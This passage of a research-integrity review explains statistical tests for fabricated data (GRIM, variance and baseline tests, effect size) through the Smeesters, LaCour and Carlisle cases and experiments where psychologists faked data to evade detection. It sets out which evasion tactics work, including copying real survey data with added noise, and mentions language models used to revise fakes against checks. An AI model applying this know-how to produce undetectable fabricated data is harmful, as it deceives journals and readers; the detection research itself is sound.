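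Gever (2012) reports in *Stats Can Trip Up Scientific Data Fabricators* that Smeesters denied inventing the data and said he had lost the originals in a computer crash. He admitted leaving out some data points that weakened his hypotheses, which he called common practice. He also told the university committee that he might have marked two quiz questions wrongly. Simonsohn answered that marking errors add noise, whereas the scores had too little of it. Leaving out inattentive participants also cannot explain why the remaining ones avoided round prices. Akst reports in *Another Victim of Suspicious Data* that Smeesters resigned after the inquiry found evidence of misconduct in two papers. Sanna also resigned. Simonsohn called both cases fabrication in his draft of July 2012, but in the abstract of the published version, *Just Post It*, he wrote of "suspected fraud", which is safer because neither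 researcher confessed.

Neither man could have known about the test. Simonsohn first posted his paper on 22 July 2012, and when Smeesters's case became public earlier that summer, outsiders had to reconstruct the method from the committee's report. Since then anyone has been able to look up how much standard deviations should vary between groups of 15. A fabricator who generates each group separately with a computer doesn't need to look it up, because the averages and standard deviations will vary by the right amount anyway. The T-shirt prices would be harder to correct, because nobody can calculate from theory how often shoppers name a multiple of five or how closely two prices are correlated. The fabricator would have to know how real shoppers behave, or have real data on them.

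For this reason Simonsohn wanted journals to make authors post their raw data unless they had a good excuse. When he asked authors for data, they most often answered that they no longer had any, for reasons such as stolen laptops and failed disks. He considered a third researcher almost certainly guilty, but without the raw data nobody could confirm the suspicion or clear the person. Data Colada, the blog he helps to write, later gave another example of what raw data can expose. In one data set, people who reported more shame reported slightly less embarrassment, although these are nearly the same emotion.

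His proposal would also help fabricators, who could study other people's posted data to learn what real measurements look like. Simonsohn does not discuss this possibility in his draft. A separate dispute soon arose over whether publishing the tests themselves helps fabricators.

### Averages that no group of people could produce

In 2016, Nick Brown and James Heathers released a much simpler test called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which requires only a division. Suppose 28 people rate something in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and an article reports an average of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average that rounds to 5.18, and a total of 146 gives one that rounds to 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so something in the article is wrong.

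Between one whole number and the next there are 100 possible values with two decimals, and 28 people can produce only 28 of them. A made-up average therefore has a 28% chance of being possible, and the chance that ten made-up averages are all possible is about three in a million. The test gets weaker as the group grows, and with 100 people or more every two-decimal average is possible. It also fails when 28 people each answer four questions and the article reports the overall average, because they give 112 answers, which is more than 100.

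*The GRIM Test* applied the method to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 contained averages that could be checked this way. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had more than one. Fraud cannot be nearly that common, so most of the errors must be innocent. For instance, if one of the 28 people in the example skipped the question, the article would report a correct average, 5.19 (140/27), with the wrong sample size. A 2026 commentary, *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, lists two conditions for using the test, both of which critics have violated: the answers must be whole numbers, and the reader must know how many there were.

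Jordan Anaya soon extended GRIM to standard deviations. This kind of checking became widely known in 2017, when he and others found large numbers of impossible figures in papers by Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University. That case too mainly involved misreported and badly documented data, so GRIM is known more for detecting careless reporting than fabrication.

GRIM works against people who invent averages without inventing the answers behind them. It can expose fabrications like the sheet of means that Stapel scribbled for his colleague Vingerhoets. GRIM can't detect his usual method, which was to type a whole data file and let the software analyse it, because any average calculated from rows of whole numbers is a possible average, even if the fabricator invented the rows. Most fabricators who make a full data file will therefore pass the test without having heard of it,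 so passing is not evidence that they adapted. Their rows would still be open to all the checks that Simonsohn ran on raw data. GRIM appeared after Stapel, Fujii, Sanna, Smeesters and LaCour were exposed, so none of them can have prepared for it.

### A survey with real answers in it

In December 2014 *Science* published an article by Michael LaCour, a graduate student in political science at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a well-known professor at Columbia University. They reported that voters felt warmer towards gay people for over a year after a doorstep conversation of about 20 minutes, if the canvasser was gay. Most research on persuasion had found small effects that fade. The evidence was a panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions several times. It supposedly covered 11,948 voters in Los Angeles County, who rated their feelings on a "thermometer"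 from 0 to 100.

Unlike Stapel, LaCour posted his data in a public archive, and anyone who analysed the file got the published result. The first-wave answers also looked real. They clustered on certain numbers, above all 50, as people's answers on a feeling thermometer do. A test for digits or repeated values would have found the sort of unevenness that human respondents produce. Green's name on the paper also made the study more credible.

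David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. In late 2014, Broockman noticed that the voters' answers hardly changed between waves and that the small changes closely followed a bell curve. He ran a formal test for a bell curve, but it came out negative because he had overlooked that answers could not go below 0 or above 100, which cuts off the ends of the curve. When he posted his doubts anonymously on a forum for political scientists, the moderator deleted them. Friends and advisers mostly told him to leave the matter alone.

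The following May, Broockman and Kalla started a pilot of their own study and got far fewer people to take part than LaCour had reported. He had written that 12% of the voters he invited joined the survey and that almost 90% of them answered again later. On 15 May 2015 the two students contacted the survey firm they believed he had used, hoping to copy its procedure. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports that the firm said it had no knowledge of the project, had never had an employee by the name they gave, and could not have done much of what the article described. The students went back to the data the same day.

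### How the false panel was probably made

Broockman and colleagues concluded that a simple procedure would explain nearly everything in the file. The first wave would have been a random sample of answers from a real national survey, the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP). Each later wave would have been the first wave plus random noise from a bell curve, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 100 set to 100.

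For the first wave, the evidence is a close match with CCAP. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two data sets in the share of answers at or below any given value. The gap between LaCour's voters and CCAP's respondents was 0.9 percentage points, no more than one would expect between two samples from the same population. The gap between LaCour's voters and each of five other data sets, one from Philadelphia, one from Miami and three from the American National Election Studies, was between 17 and 28 points. His voters supposedly lived in Los Angeles, so they should have resembled the Californians in CCAP more than CCAP's respondents as a whole, but the gap rose to 6 points when the three researchers kept only the Californians.

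The later waves were less lifelike. These are the counts for the voters in the second of LaCour's two experiments whom no canvasser was meant to visit:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who answered | 1,203 | 1,039 | 1,055 | 1,066 |
| Answered exactly 50 | 231 | 34 | 23 | 20 |
| Answered exactly 0 | 1 | 38 | 38 | 45 |

In the first wave 19% of voters chose 50, but in the second wave only 3% did. Adding random noise has this effect because it moves scores of 50 to nearby numbers such as 47 or 56, whether or not they are round. It also explains the sudden zeros, since the noise would have taken some voters who started near the bottom of the scale below it, leaving them at 0.

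LaCour might have changed the form of the question after the first wave, and a new answer scale could also make the 50s disappear. The correlations between waves argue against this. If every later wave is the first wave plus fresh noise, two later waves have nothing in common except the first. Their correlation should then obey the product rule that some of Stapel's data broke. For waves 2 and 3 the product of their correlations with the first wave is

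$$0.972 \times 0.959 = 0.932$$

and the correlation in the file was 0.931. Real people would have broken the rule. A voter who has warmed to gay people by wave 2 will probably still feel warmer in wave 3, and a new form of the question would affect both waves in similar ways. Either would give waves 2 and 3 something extra in common.

The correlations were also far too high. People who answer a feeling thermometer twice often give quite different ratings, but here the first two waves had a correlation of 0.97. None of the 3,160 later answers fell far outside the range expected from a bell curve, although in a real survey of that size somebody misreads the scale or answers carelessly.

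Another irregularity in LaCour's data was that voters who answered the door had the same attitudes at the start as those who did not, apart from chance differences. The people canvassers reach usually differ from those they miss. Carlisle's baseline test looks for groups that are less random than they should be, whereas these groups looked randomly chosen even though voters had sorted themselves by being at home or not.

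Broockman and colleagues argued that many of the irregularities had one simple explanation, though they did not think any one finding was conclusive. To check this explanation, they added noise to the CCAP data themselves and got a distribution statistically indistinguishable from LaCour's third wave. Their CCAP file lacked the question on same-sex marriage, so they could compare only the thermometer.

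### What copying real data gains and costs

By copying real survey answers, LaCour reproduced people's habits in choosing numbers, which Smeesters's T-shirt prices lacked. The real respondents had favoured 50 and avoided 0, so he didn't need to know about these habits or work out how common they were. The two thermometer samples also varied as random samples do, because they apparently were real random samples of people other than those he claimed to have surveyed.

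But real answers come from a real survey, and anyone who finds that survey can compare the two files. LaCour's article made the survey easier to find because it took the wording of the thermometer question from CCAP and described a CCAP result, and few other surveys had asked that question. CCAP was not generally available, which may have made it seem like a safe source. However, another political scientist had posted the relevant part alongside an unrelated article, and Kalla found it there on 16 May. Simonsohn's remedy of posting data therefore helped the critics twice, since they needed both LaCour's posted file and the posted CCAP data to find the match.

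Adding noise to copied data can hide the copying, but it also destroys the details that made the original worth copying. LaCour's first wave had no added noise, so it kept the cluster of answers at 50 and matched its source, CCAP. The noise in the later waves left conspicuous signs of its own, namely bell curves and a missing cluster at 50. Critics would still have had this evidence if nobody had posted CCAP, but probably not proof of where the data came from.

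Enquiries beyond the dataset produced evidence that statistical tests could not. When Green heard about the findings, he said he would request a retraction unless LaCour could explain them. LaCour then admitted misdescribing at least part of his data collection. On 19 May Green asked *Science* to retract the article, and the journal did so later that month without LaCour's consent. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that LaCour also admitted that the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist, and that he appears to have forged an email from an invented representative of the survey firm. More realistic noise in the data would not have hidden any of this, because the firm would still have had no record of the survey.

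Of the people exposed in these years, only LaCour could have read Carlisle's and Simonsohn's papers before his data appeared. His file would probably have passed their main tests, because random sampling and random noise give averages and standard deviations that vary by the right amount. But there is no sign that he knew about the tests or was adapting to them. He could have chosen his method for convenience, since sampling a real survey and adding noise takes a few lines of code and is much less work than typing in data for 11,948 voters by hand. Someone trying to pass statistical checks would also have been unlikely to post later waves in which the most common answer had vanished.

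## 2016 to 2019: researchers are asked to fabricate data that would escape detection

Statisticians had exposed several fabricators by 2015, but as far as anyone knows, none of the fabricators had tried to pass a statistical test, so it is hard to learn from their cases how well the tests work against someone who does. Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, had once worked as a research assistant for Stapel and suspected nothing. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) reports two experiments in which he, Voelkel, Wicherts and van Assen paid psychologists to fabricate data and try to escape detection. Some colleagues thought it unethical to ask scientists to do this. Hartgerink replied that nobody knew enough about how researchers fabricate data to simulate it on a computer, and that the known cases include only people who were caught.

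### Fabricated summary results

Both experiments used well-known psychological effects so that the team could compare the fabricated data with genuine data. The experiment on summary results used the anchoring effect, in which people who have just considered a high number give higher estimates than people who have just considered a low one. In the Many Labs project, 36 laboratories had tested this effect with questions about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States.

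In April 2016 the team emailed 1,000 psychologists, picked at random from 2,038 who had published a paper in 2015, and 39 people sent in fabricated results. Participants could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose fakes were hardest to detect could each win another $50. All participants knew the team would examine their data with statistical methods for detecting fabrication, but not which methods. The prizes came to about $4 per participant, so participants had little reason to spend days on the task.

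Each participant filled in a spreadsheet with averages and standard deviations for men and women who had seen a low or a high anchor, 32 numbers in all. Every group supposedly had 25 people. The results had to show an effect of the anchor, no difference between the sexes, and the same anchoring effect in both. The spreadsheet ran the significance tests immediately and showed a check mark when a result met the requirement. Participants could adjust their numbers until the hypotheses held, but they couldn't see how those numbers would do on the fraud checks.

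Hartgerink scored each check by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine data set. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the genuine data look more suspicious than the fakes.

He expected participants to make the sexes too similar, as Fujii had done with the groups in his trials. To detect this, he combined the $k$ p-values above 0.05 into one statistic, which rises as they approach 1:

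$$\chi^2_{2k} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(1-\frac{p_i-0.05}{0.95}\right)$$

Four p-values of 0.9, for example, give 18.0, a total that four independent p-values from genuine data would reach only about 2% of the time. The test hardly distinguished fabricated data from genuine data, with an AUROC of 0.50 for differences between the sexes and 0.52 for differences in their anchoring effects. Hartgerink points out that participants saw each of these results as they worked. The excessive regularity in Stapel's work appeared only when somebody compared averages across experiments, which a fabricator is less likely to do.

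He also used Simonsohn's test for standard deviations that are too similar. His preregistered version treated all 16 standard deviations in a data set as estimates of the same quantity, although some were in miles and others in numbers of babies. It flagged none of the 75 data sets with one measure of similarity and all of them with another. When he compared only groups that had answered the same question after the same anchor, the AUROC rose to 0.83, and at a threshold of 1% the test caught 9 of the 39 fakes and flagged none of the 36 genuine sets. However, this was the best of 28 variants he tried on the same data, and finding no false alarms in 36 sets is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

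The size of the anchoring effect was a simpler sign of fabrication. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.89 in the fakes and 0.66 in the genuine data. Squared, these correlations mean that the anchor explained 79% of the variation in the fakes and 44% in the genuine data. On each of the four questions, more than half of the fake effects were larger than all 36 genuine ones, and the AUROCs were around 0.74.

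The experiment was too small to establish whether effect size or the variance test works better. With 39 fakes and 36 genuine sets, an AUROC of 0.75 is uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction, nearly four times as much as the confidence intervals in Hartgerink's dissertation suggest. The team chose the prizewinners by combining the p-value test with the variance test, as originally planned. This combination had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the winning fakes may not have been unusually good.

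### Fabricated individual data

For individual data, the team used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. A later Many Labs project supplied 21 genuine data sets.

In their funding proposal, *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen planned to recruit 20 Dutch and Flemish researchers who had published on the task and to give each of them 45 minutes. Only 2 of the 80 they approached took part, so the team wrote to another 1,659 people at Dutch psychology departments. In the end 28 people fabricated data. Each received €100, and the three whose fakes were hardest to detect could win another €100. They could work for as long as they liked before an interview in early 2017 about their methods. Each invented an average response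 time and a standard deviation for each of 25 people in both conditions, 100 numbers in total. Again they knew that statistical tests would be used, but not which ones.

Tests of the last digits did no better than chance at detecting fabricated data. Hartgerink had expected people to be bad at inventing evenly spread digits and was surprised that these participants managed it. But he ran each test on only 25 numbers, half the minimum he recommends and too few to catch most fakes with uneven digits. Most participants also used a random number generator. The result is therefore weak evidence that people can invent such digits themselves.

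Testing the first digits of average response times against Benford's law identified the fakes less accurately than chance. The law applies to numbers that range over several powers of ten, but hardly any response takes less than 50 milliseconds or more than 2,000. All the sets of averages broke the law, whether genuine or fake, but the fakes came closer to obeying it, probably because the invented averages were more spread out. The AUROCs were 0.04 and 0.02, so an investigator using the law to tell a fake data set from a genuine one would have picked the wrong one nearly every time.

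On the variance test, every fabricated set looked more suspicious than every genuine one. The invented people differed less than real people do in how steady their response times were. A test of the relation between each person's average time and standard deviation also helped distinguish fabricated from genuine sets, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83 in the two conditions. This second test had an unfair advantage because Hartgerink estimated the normal relation from the same 21 genuine sets he then tested.

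Effect size distinguished fake from genuine data almost as well as the variance test, with an AUROC of 0.981. Only 3 of the 28 fakes had a Stroop effect within the range of the genuine ones. Hartgerink had not registered this test in advance, but he reused it from the anchoring experiment rather than picking it from many variants.

| Test | AUROC, anchoring (39 fakes, 36 genuine) | AUROC, Stroop (28 fakes, 21 genuine) |
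|---|---|---|
| Too many p-values near 1 | 0.50–0.52 | – |
| First digits (Benford's law) | – | 0.02–0.55 |
| Last digits | – | 0.38–0.51 |
| Relations between averages and standard deviations | – | 0.55–0.83 |
| Effect size | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Standard deviations too similar (best version) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Planned combination of tests | 0.58 | 0.96 |

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

An editor could not have used the variance test to tell whether a single data set was fake, even though its AUROC was perfect. An AUROC depends only on the order in which a test ranks the data sets. Suppose that the genuine sets had p-values between 0.003 and 0.006 and the fakes had p-values below 0.001. The AUROC would be 1, but the usual threshold of 0.05 would flag the genuine sets as well as the fakes. The Stroop experiment was similar. Every data set, genuine or fabricated, had a p-value of at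 most 0.006 on the variance test and at most 0.003 on the combined test.

The variance test calculates its p-values by assuming that, in honest data, all 25 people have the same underlying variability and their response times follow a bell curve. Real response times fit neither assumption, so a p-value of 0.006 does not mean that honest data would look this odd only six times in a thousand.

Hartgerink therefore recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic. Published articles are a poor source for this comparison because journals prefer striking results, which inflates published effects and makes an exaggerated fake harder to spot. He suggests using large replication projects instead, but few topics have one, and a new effect has none. If one person has several suspect studies, he advises trying various tests on one study and then checking the others with only the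 tests that found something. He would also look more closely at any effect with a correlation above 0.95. He opposes widespread automatic screening because a fake may be irregular in one respect and normal in others, and honest data can look fraudulent when they violate a test's assumptions.

### Random number generators and borrowed data

In the anchoring experiment, 11 participants said they had used a random number generator. Their fabricated effects were harder to tell from genuine ones, with an AUROC that averaged 0.604 over the four questions, compared with 0.797 for the other 28 participants. But with only 11 fakes in the group, an AUROC of 0.6 on any one question is uncertain by about 0.2 either way. Participants also chose whether to use a generator, and those who did may have known more about statistics.

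The difference did not reappear in the Stroop experiment. The AUROC for effect size was 0.985 for the 19 participants who used a generator and 0.974 for the 9 who did not, and the variance test separated fabricated from real data perfectly in both groups. Some other tests worked slightly better on fakes made with a generator and some slightly worse.

A likely reason is that a random number generator only adds chance variation around the values the user enters. It does not reduce an exaggerated Stroop effect, and it gives 25 fictional people the same variability unless the user specifies otherwise. Simonsohn had argued that a fabricator needs to understand both chance and the subject, and a generator helps only with chance.

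In the interviews, some participants said they had used Many Labs or other open data to make their fakes, and thought this would make the fakes harder to detect. Hartgerink did not test this separately. But the variance test ranked all 28 fakes as more suspicious than any genuine set, so using open data cannot have protected any of them from that test. These participants may have lost the realistic features of the original data when they altered it, as LaCour did when he added noise.

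The interviewers also planned to ask whether participants knew of any tests for fabricated data, which might have shown whether such knowledge helped. The team intended to relate each person's strategy to the test results, but Hartgerink notes in *Understanding data fabrication* that he discontinued that project for lack of time. The transcripts are public. The experiments also had no comparison group that fabricated data without expecting a test. They are good evidence of which tests work against people who expect to be tested, but they cannot show whether that expectation changed how anyone fabricated data.

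### Fabricated articles in real journals

Crone thought the Tilburg design was highly contrived and doubted that its results would apply to real fraud. He took 70 psychology articles that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data and matched them with 366 other articles, normally from the same journal and year and with similar methods.

Effect size again worked best. Crone measured it as the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and the median was 0.95 in the retracted articles and 0.57 in the control articles. Of the 36 retracted articles he could compare individually with their matches, 19 had significantly larger effects. He did not run the same comparison on the control articles, so its false positive rate is unknown.

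The other methods did not help identify the retracted articles. The test for too many high p-values flagged none of them and 3% of the controls. About 98% of the averages in both groups passed GRIM, and the results were similar for GRIMMER, which extends GRIM to standard deviations. The GRIM and GRIMMER results are inconclusive, however, because Crone had to estimate many group sizes from the total number of participants. A program that recalculates p-values from the other reported figures found mistakes in 5.9% of the results in retracted articles and 9.3% of those in controls. Crone suggests that fabricators may check their reporting especially carefully, but ordinary software will also produce consistent figures from a false data file like Stapel's.

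Crone's fabricators had careers at stake, unlike the volunteers in Tilburg, but all of them had been caught. Many of the articles were probably by Stapel, and investigators had cited his enormous effects as part of the evidence against him. Effect size may therefore look like a good check in this sample partly because it had helped to expose the people in it. The Tilburg study avoids this problem because the team included every fake, so the agreement between the two studies is stronger evidence than either result alone. Neither study can show that effect size would still reveal fabrication once fabricators knew it was being checked, and they could easily choose a smaller effect.

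### Should investigators keep their checks secret?

Hartgerink regarded his own work as dual use, meaning that it could serve both good and harmful purposes, like research on biological agents that could become weapons. He released the software for his tests because he expected it to help more investigators than fabricators.

The case for keeping fraud checks secret also has serious support. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* (2024) describes a debate among research integrity specialists, some of whom would rather not share their methods for detecting paper mills, the businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, because the mills can adjust. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (2023), which presents a screening list for clinical trials, concedes that fabricators can use the list to make a paper that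 satisfies every item. The argument for secrecy is strongest against mills, because a mill that learns a check once can use that knowledge in hundreds of manuscripts. Publishing a check is also irreversible, while an editor who keeps one private can still publish it later. And a journal does not need thousands of amateur investigators if a few trained staff can run the check on every submission.

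Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a test they cannot see. One version of Hartgerink's planned variance test flagged all 36 genuine data sets, and he discovered this only because he could try it on data he had good reason to trust. An editor with a private test might never discover such a mistake, and an author whom the test wrongly flagged could not contest the result. Secret methods also slow other investigators. *Identifying fabricated networks* reports that an open collection of suspicious papers made it possible to validate a new way of finding paper mills, and on balance it favours transparency.

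A check in regular use probably wouldn't stay secret either. A paper mill that submits many manuscripts can compare the ones a journal rejects with the ones it accepts, and may work out what the journal is looking for. Publishing a new check lets anyone apply it to existing articles, whose authors can no longer change their data. Fujii's trials, for example, were already in print when Carlisle worked out his method. This benefit is largest at first and shrinks as better-informed fabricators publish new articles.

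How useful a check remains once fabricators know about it probably depends on what it measures. The last-digit test loses most of its value against anyone who has heard of it. A request for hospital records loses much less, because forging them takes work even if the fabricator knows about the request months in advance. Hartgerink also wanted researchers to attack their own checks, as security experts do when they try to break into a client's network. Others have since done this using language models, which tested their fakes and then revised them. Such attacks can help identify checks that remain mostly effective once they are known.

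### Designing a test that people can cheat

Economists have studied how to design a test when the person taking it knows how it works. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a test-taker who can also secretly falsify what goes into the test, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. One of its examples is a carmaker whose software lowers a car's emissions only while a regulator is measuring them.

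The idea also applies to a journal that wants to publish only trials with at least 50 real patients. Suppose that a publication is worth €10,000 to a researcher and that each invented patient costs €200 in forged paperwork. If the journal asks for 50 patients, someone with 10 real ones can invent the other 40 for €8,000 and come out ahead. The journal should instead set the pass mark $m$ so that a researcher with exactly 50 real patients would just break even by cheating:

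$$200\,(m-50) = 10{,}000, \qquad m = 100$$

With a pass mark of 100, anyone with fewer than 50 real patients would have to spend more than €10,000, so they have no reason to try. Researchers with between 50 and 99 can still gain by inventing the rest, and the journal accepts their studies, as it wanted to. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test has to allow it. That may be tolerable for car emissions, but a journal would be printing data on invented patients. A stricter pass mark is therefore a poor remedy for fabrication in science, even where it keeps out the worst studies.

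Now suppose that software cuts the cost of an invented patient to €20, and that no trial in the field has more than 200 patients. Someone with no patients at all can fake the largest possible trial for €4,000, so no pass mark will deter them. All the journal can do is make success less certain. If it accepts trials of 200 patients only 40% of the time, at random, a fake is worth

$$0.4 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}000$$

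euros on average, which only covers its cost. The journal would then turn away most of the best genuine trials. As the cost falls further, so does the chance of acceptance that the journal can safely offer. When falsification is free, the test is worthless, and the journal has to decide as if it had no test. (This assumes that the average submission is not good enough to publish.)

In this model, a published test can work well unless fabricators can fake its input with little effort or sacrifice. Someone who knows the last-digit test can pass it with almost no effort. Effect size is less clear-cut. Typing in a smaller effect is easy, but journals may be less interested in the result, and Stapel's students never managed to publish the modest findings of their real experiments. The model assumes that all tests are public and all fabricators know them, so it cannot settle whether an easily passed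 check is worth keeping secret.

A test can remain useful even when falsification is free if the person who makes the decision can see how much of it is going on. Take a company that submits 100 studies to a regulator, 30 sound and 70 unsound. Approving a sound study does as much good as approving an unsound one does harm. The regulator gives three grades:

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
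| 30 sound studies | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 unsound studies | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The middle grade has equal numbers of sound and unsound studies, which is just good enough for approval, so the company gets 40 studies approved. Suppose it now makes 30 of the unsound studies look sound. These get grades in the same proportions as real sound studies, 20 high and 10 middle. The middle grade then has more unsound studies than sound ones, so a regulator who knows about the falsification stops approving studies with that grade. The high grade now has 20 of each, which is just good enough for approval. The company again gets 40 approvals, and falsifying more or fewer studies would leave it worse off.

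With only two grades, the company could have cancelled out the test's entire benefit. The middle grade protects the regulator because even a little falsification makes that grade worthless to the company. When there are only two kinds of study, as here, Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test preserves at least half of what the regulator would gain from knowing the truth, even if falsification costs nothing. The regulator would do even better if it could commit in advance to rejecting everything from a company that falsifies. Both approaches require knowing how much a company falsifies. A regulator could estimate this by auditing some of a large company's studies, but a journal can hardly do so for a researcher who submits a single article.

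## 2017 to 2026: journals ask for raw data and paper mills change their methods

Carlisle first used his baseline test on authors whom colleagues already suspected, such as Fujii. *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) applied it to 5,087 randomised trials, whether or not anyone suspected their authors. Six anaesthesia journals and two general medical journals had published the trials between 2000 and 2015. By chance alone, 10% of trials should have had a combined p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1, meaning that their groups were unusually different or unusually alike. The figure was 15.2% for the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% for the 72 retracted ones.

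Retracted trials therefore looked odder on average, but the test identified few of them individually. At a threshold of one in 10,000, it should have flagged about one trial at most by chance. It flagged 82 unretracted trials but only 8 retracted ones, 7 of which were Fujii's. The other 64 retracted trials passed. Some of them may have had genuine data, because journals also retract trials that lacked ethical approval. Even so, the test did poorly for one that authors could not have known about before 2012.

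### Innocent reasons for odd baseline data

Carlisle listed unintentional error, correlated measurements and poor methods alongside fraud as possible causes of the pattern. Nick Brown, one of GRIM's two creators, soon found examples. In *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (2017), he examined three trials ranked among the most suspicious in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

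One was a trial of a hepatitis drug for children. It reported three scores for liver damage, but one was the sum of the other two, so the test counted the same difference twice. Leaving out the total changed the probability from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 750. In an epilepsy trial, one group's average IQ of 92.0 was probably a typing error, since either 96 or 103 would have roughly matched the article's p-value. A table in a psoriasis paper labelled standard deviations as standard errors. Taken literally, it gave the patients' ages a standard deviation of about 80 years. Correcting the label raised the trial's overall p-value from 0.006 to 0.79.

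The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated trials with a p-value below 0.01, which led it to retract PREDIMED, a famous nutrition trial. Its baseline data had a probability below $10^{-21}$, yet Carlisle considers it the only one of his discoveries that did not involve deceit.

Brown also doubted that a cluster of large differences is a good sign of fabrication, since fabricators usually want their groups to look alike. In the newest and broadest use of the test, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Klang and Olsson (2026) applied it to 568 trials from every field of medicine, which PubMed had added during 18 days in February 2022. They found extreme results in 26.2% of trials, compared with the expected 10%. The groups were too different in 18.3% of trials and too alike in 7.9%, when chance would produce 5% of each. Most of the excess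 therefore came from large differences, which a fabricator has little reason to produce.

Correlated measurements, such as height and weight, might explain the rest. Betensky and Chiou simulated properly randomised trials and found that even moderate correlation can cause many more false alarms than the test's threshold implies (*Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, 2017). When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.2 between all the baseline variables in a trial, the share of trials with overly similar groups fell from 7.9% to 6.0%. At a correlation of 0.4, it was 3.3%, less than expected by chance.

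This uncertainty makes it hard to detect adaptation with the test. If fabricators had learned since 2012 to make their groups differ by the right amount, overly similar groups should have become rarer. But the excess in 2022 was only about 3 percentage points, and a modest change in the assumed correlation removes it.

### Asking for the spreadsheet

A typical trial report gives averages for about five baseline variables. The individual patient data behind it may fill thousands of cells, so an investigator has many more patterns to examine. From February 2017, Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked the trials submitted there. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes the results for 526 trials.

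At first he asked for a spreadsheet only when something seemed wrong, such as copied text, implausible results, odd baseline data or an author who had submitted false data before. From spring 2019 the journal routinely asked for spreadsheets from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without one (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that he would have expected a retraction after publication. He counted 40 zombies among the trials with spreadsheets and 3 among the others.

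His methods were simple but slow. He coloured the cells by value, plotted each column in the order the author had supplied it, and looked for repeated sequences. Sometimes he removed the whole numbers and compared only the decimals. In one spreadsheet of 536 patients, he found copied blocks when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. *Anaesthesia* had already published that trial after five revisions, without seeing the data. In another trial, he did not notice repeated sequences in one group's columns until the fourth revision. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers for them.

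The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates what a spreadsheet adds, because Carlisle requested spreadsheets where he expected trouble. Comparing the periods before and after the change of policy is fairer:

| | February 2017 to March 2019 | March 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Spreadsheets requested | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| Trials with false data | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |
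| Zombie trials | 8 (3%) | 35 (17%) |
| Baseline p-value below 0.01 | 17 (5%) | 8 (4%) |

Among trials submitted from China, Carlisle found false data in 4 of 47 before the change, when he saw few spreadsheets, and in 23 of 49 afterwards, when he saw nearly all of them. Chinese research can hardly have become so much worse in a year, so he must have been missing many false trials before. His suspicions had also been a poor guide to which trials were false. Half of the 16 spreadsheets he requested in the first period contained false data, compared with 43% of the later ones, most of which he requested routinely.

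These figures depend on one person's judgement. Carlisle knew who the authors were and where they worked, and he says he trusted a trial less if its authors had submitted a zombie before. He also found problems on a second or third look that he had missed on the first. Ioannidis (2020) notes in an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, that nobody measured whether another editor would have agreed with Carlisle.

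Carlisle's "false data" include wrong calculations and other errors that may be honest, so the 44% is not a rate of fraud either. After the policy change, the journal also obtained 29 spreadsheets from outside the seven countries. About two in five contained false data, but only one of those trials was a zombie. Ioannidis extrapolated the rates from the seven countries to all their trials and estimated that 200,000 to 300,000 were false, including 100,000 or more zombies. The estimate relies on only 108 spreadsheets from a single journal, including just 7 from Egypt and 4 from Iran.

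In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined 209 trials from the last year of the screening to ask whether an editor could have recognised the zombies without seeing patient data. All 35 zombies had come with a spreadsheet. They had fewer authors than other trials, each was run at a single centre, and their authors submitted them sooner after recruiting the last patient. But many sound trials had the same features. Public registration didn't help, since authors had registered 94% of the zombies and 93% of the other trials. A standard bias assessment was misleading, because it gave the worst rating to 34% of the zombies but to 44% of the trials with milder problems.

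However, Bramley and colleagues used Carlisle's verdicts without checking them. He based most of those verdicts on spreadsheets, so it is unsurprising that every trial he called a zombie had a spreadsheet. Their study is good evidence that a manuscript's features are a poor substitute for the data, but it cannot confirm that the trials were false.

### Had the authors learned to pass the baseline test?

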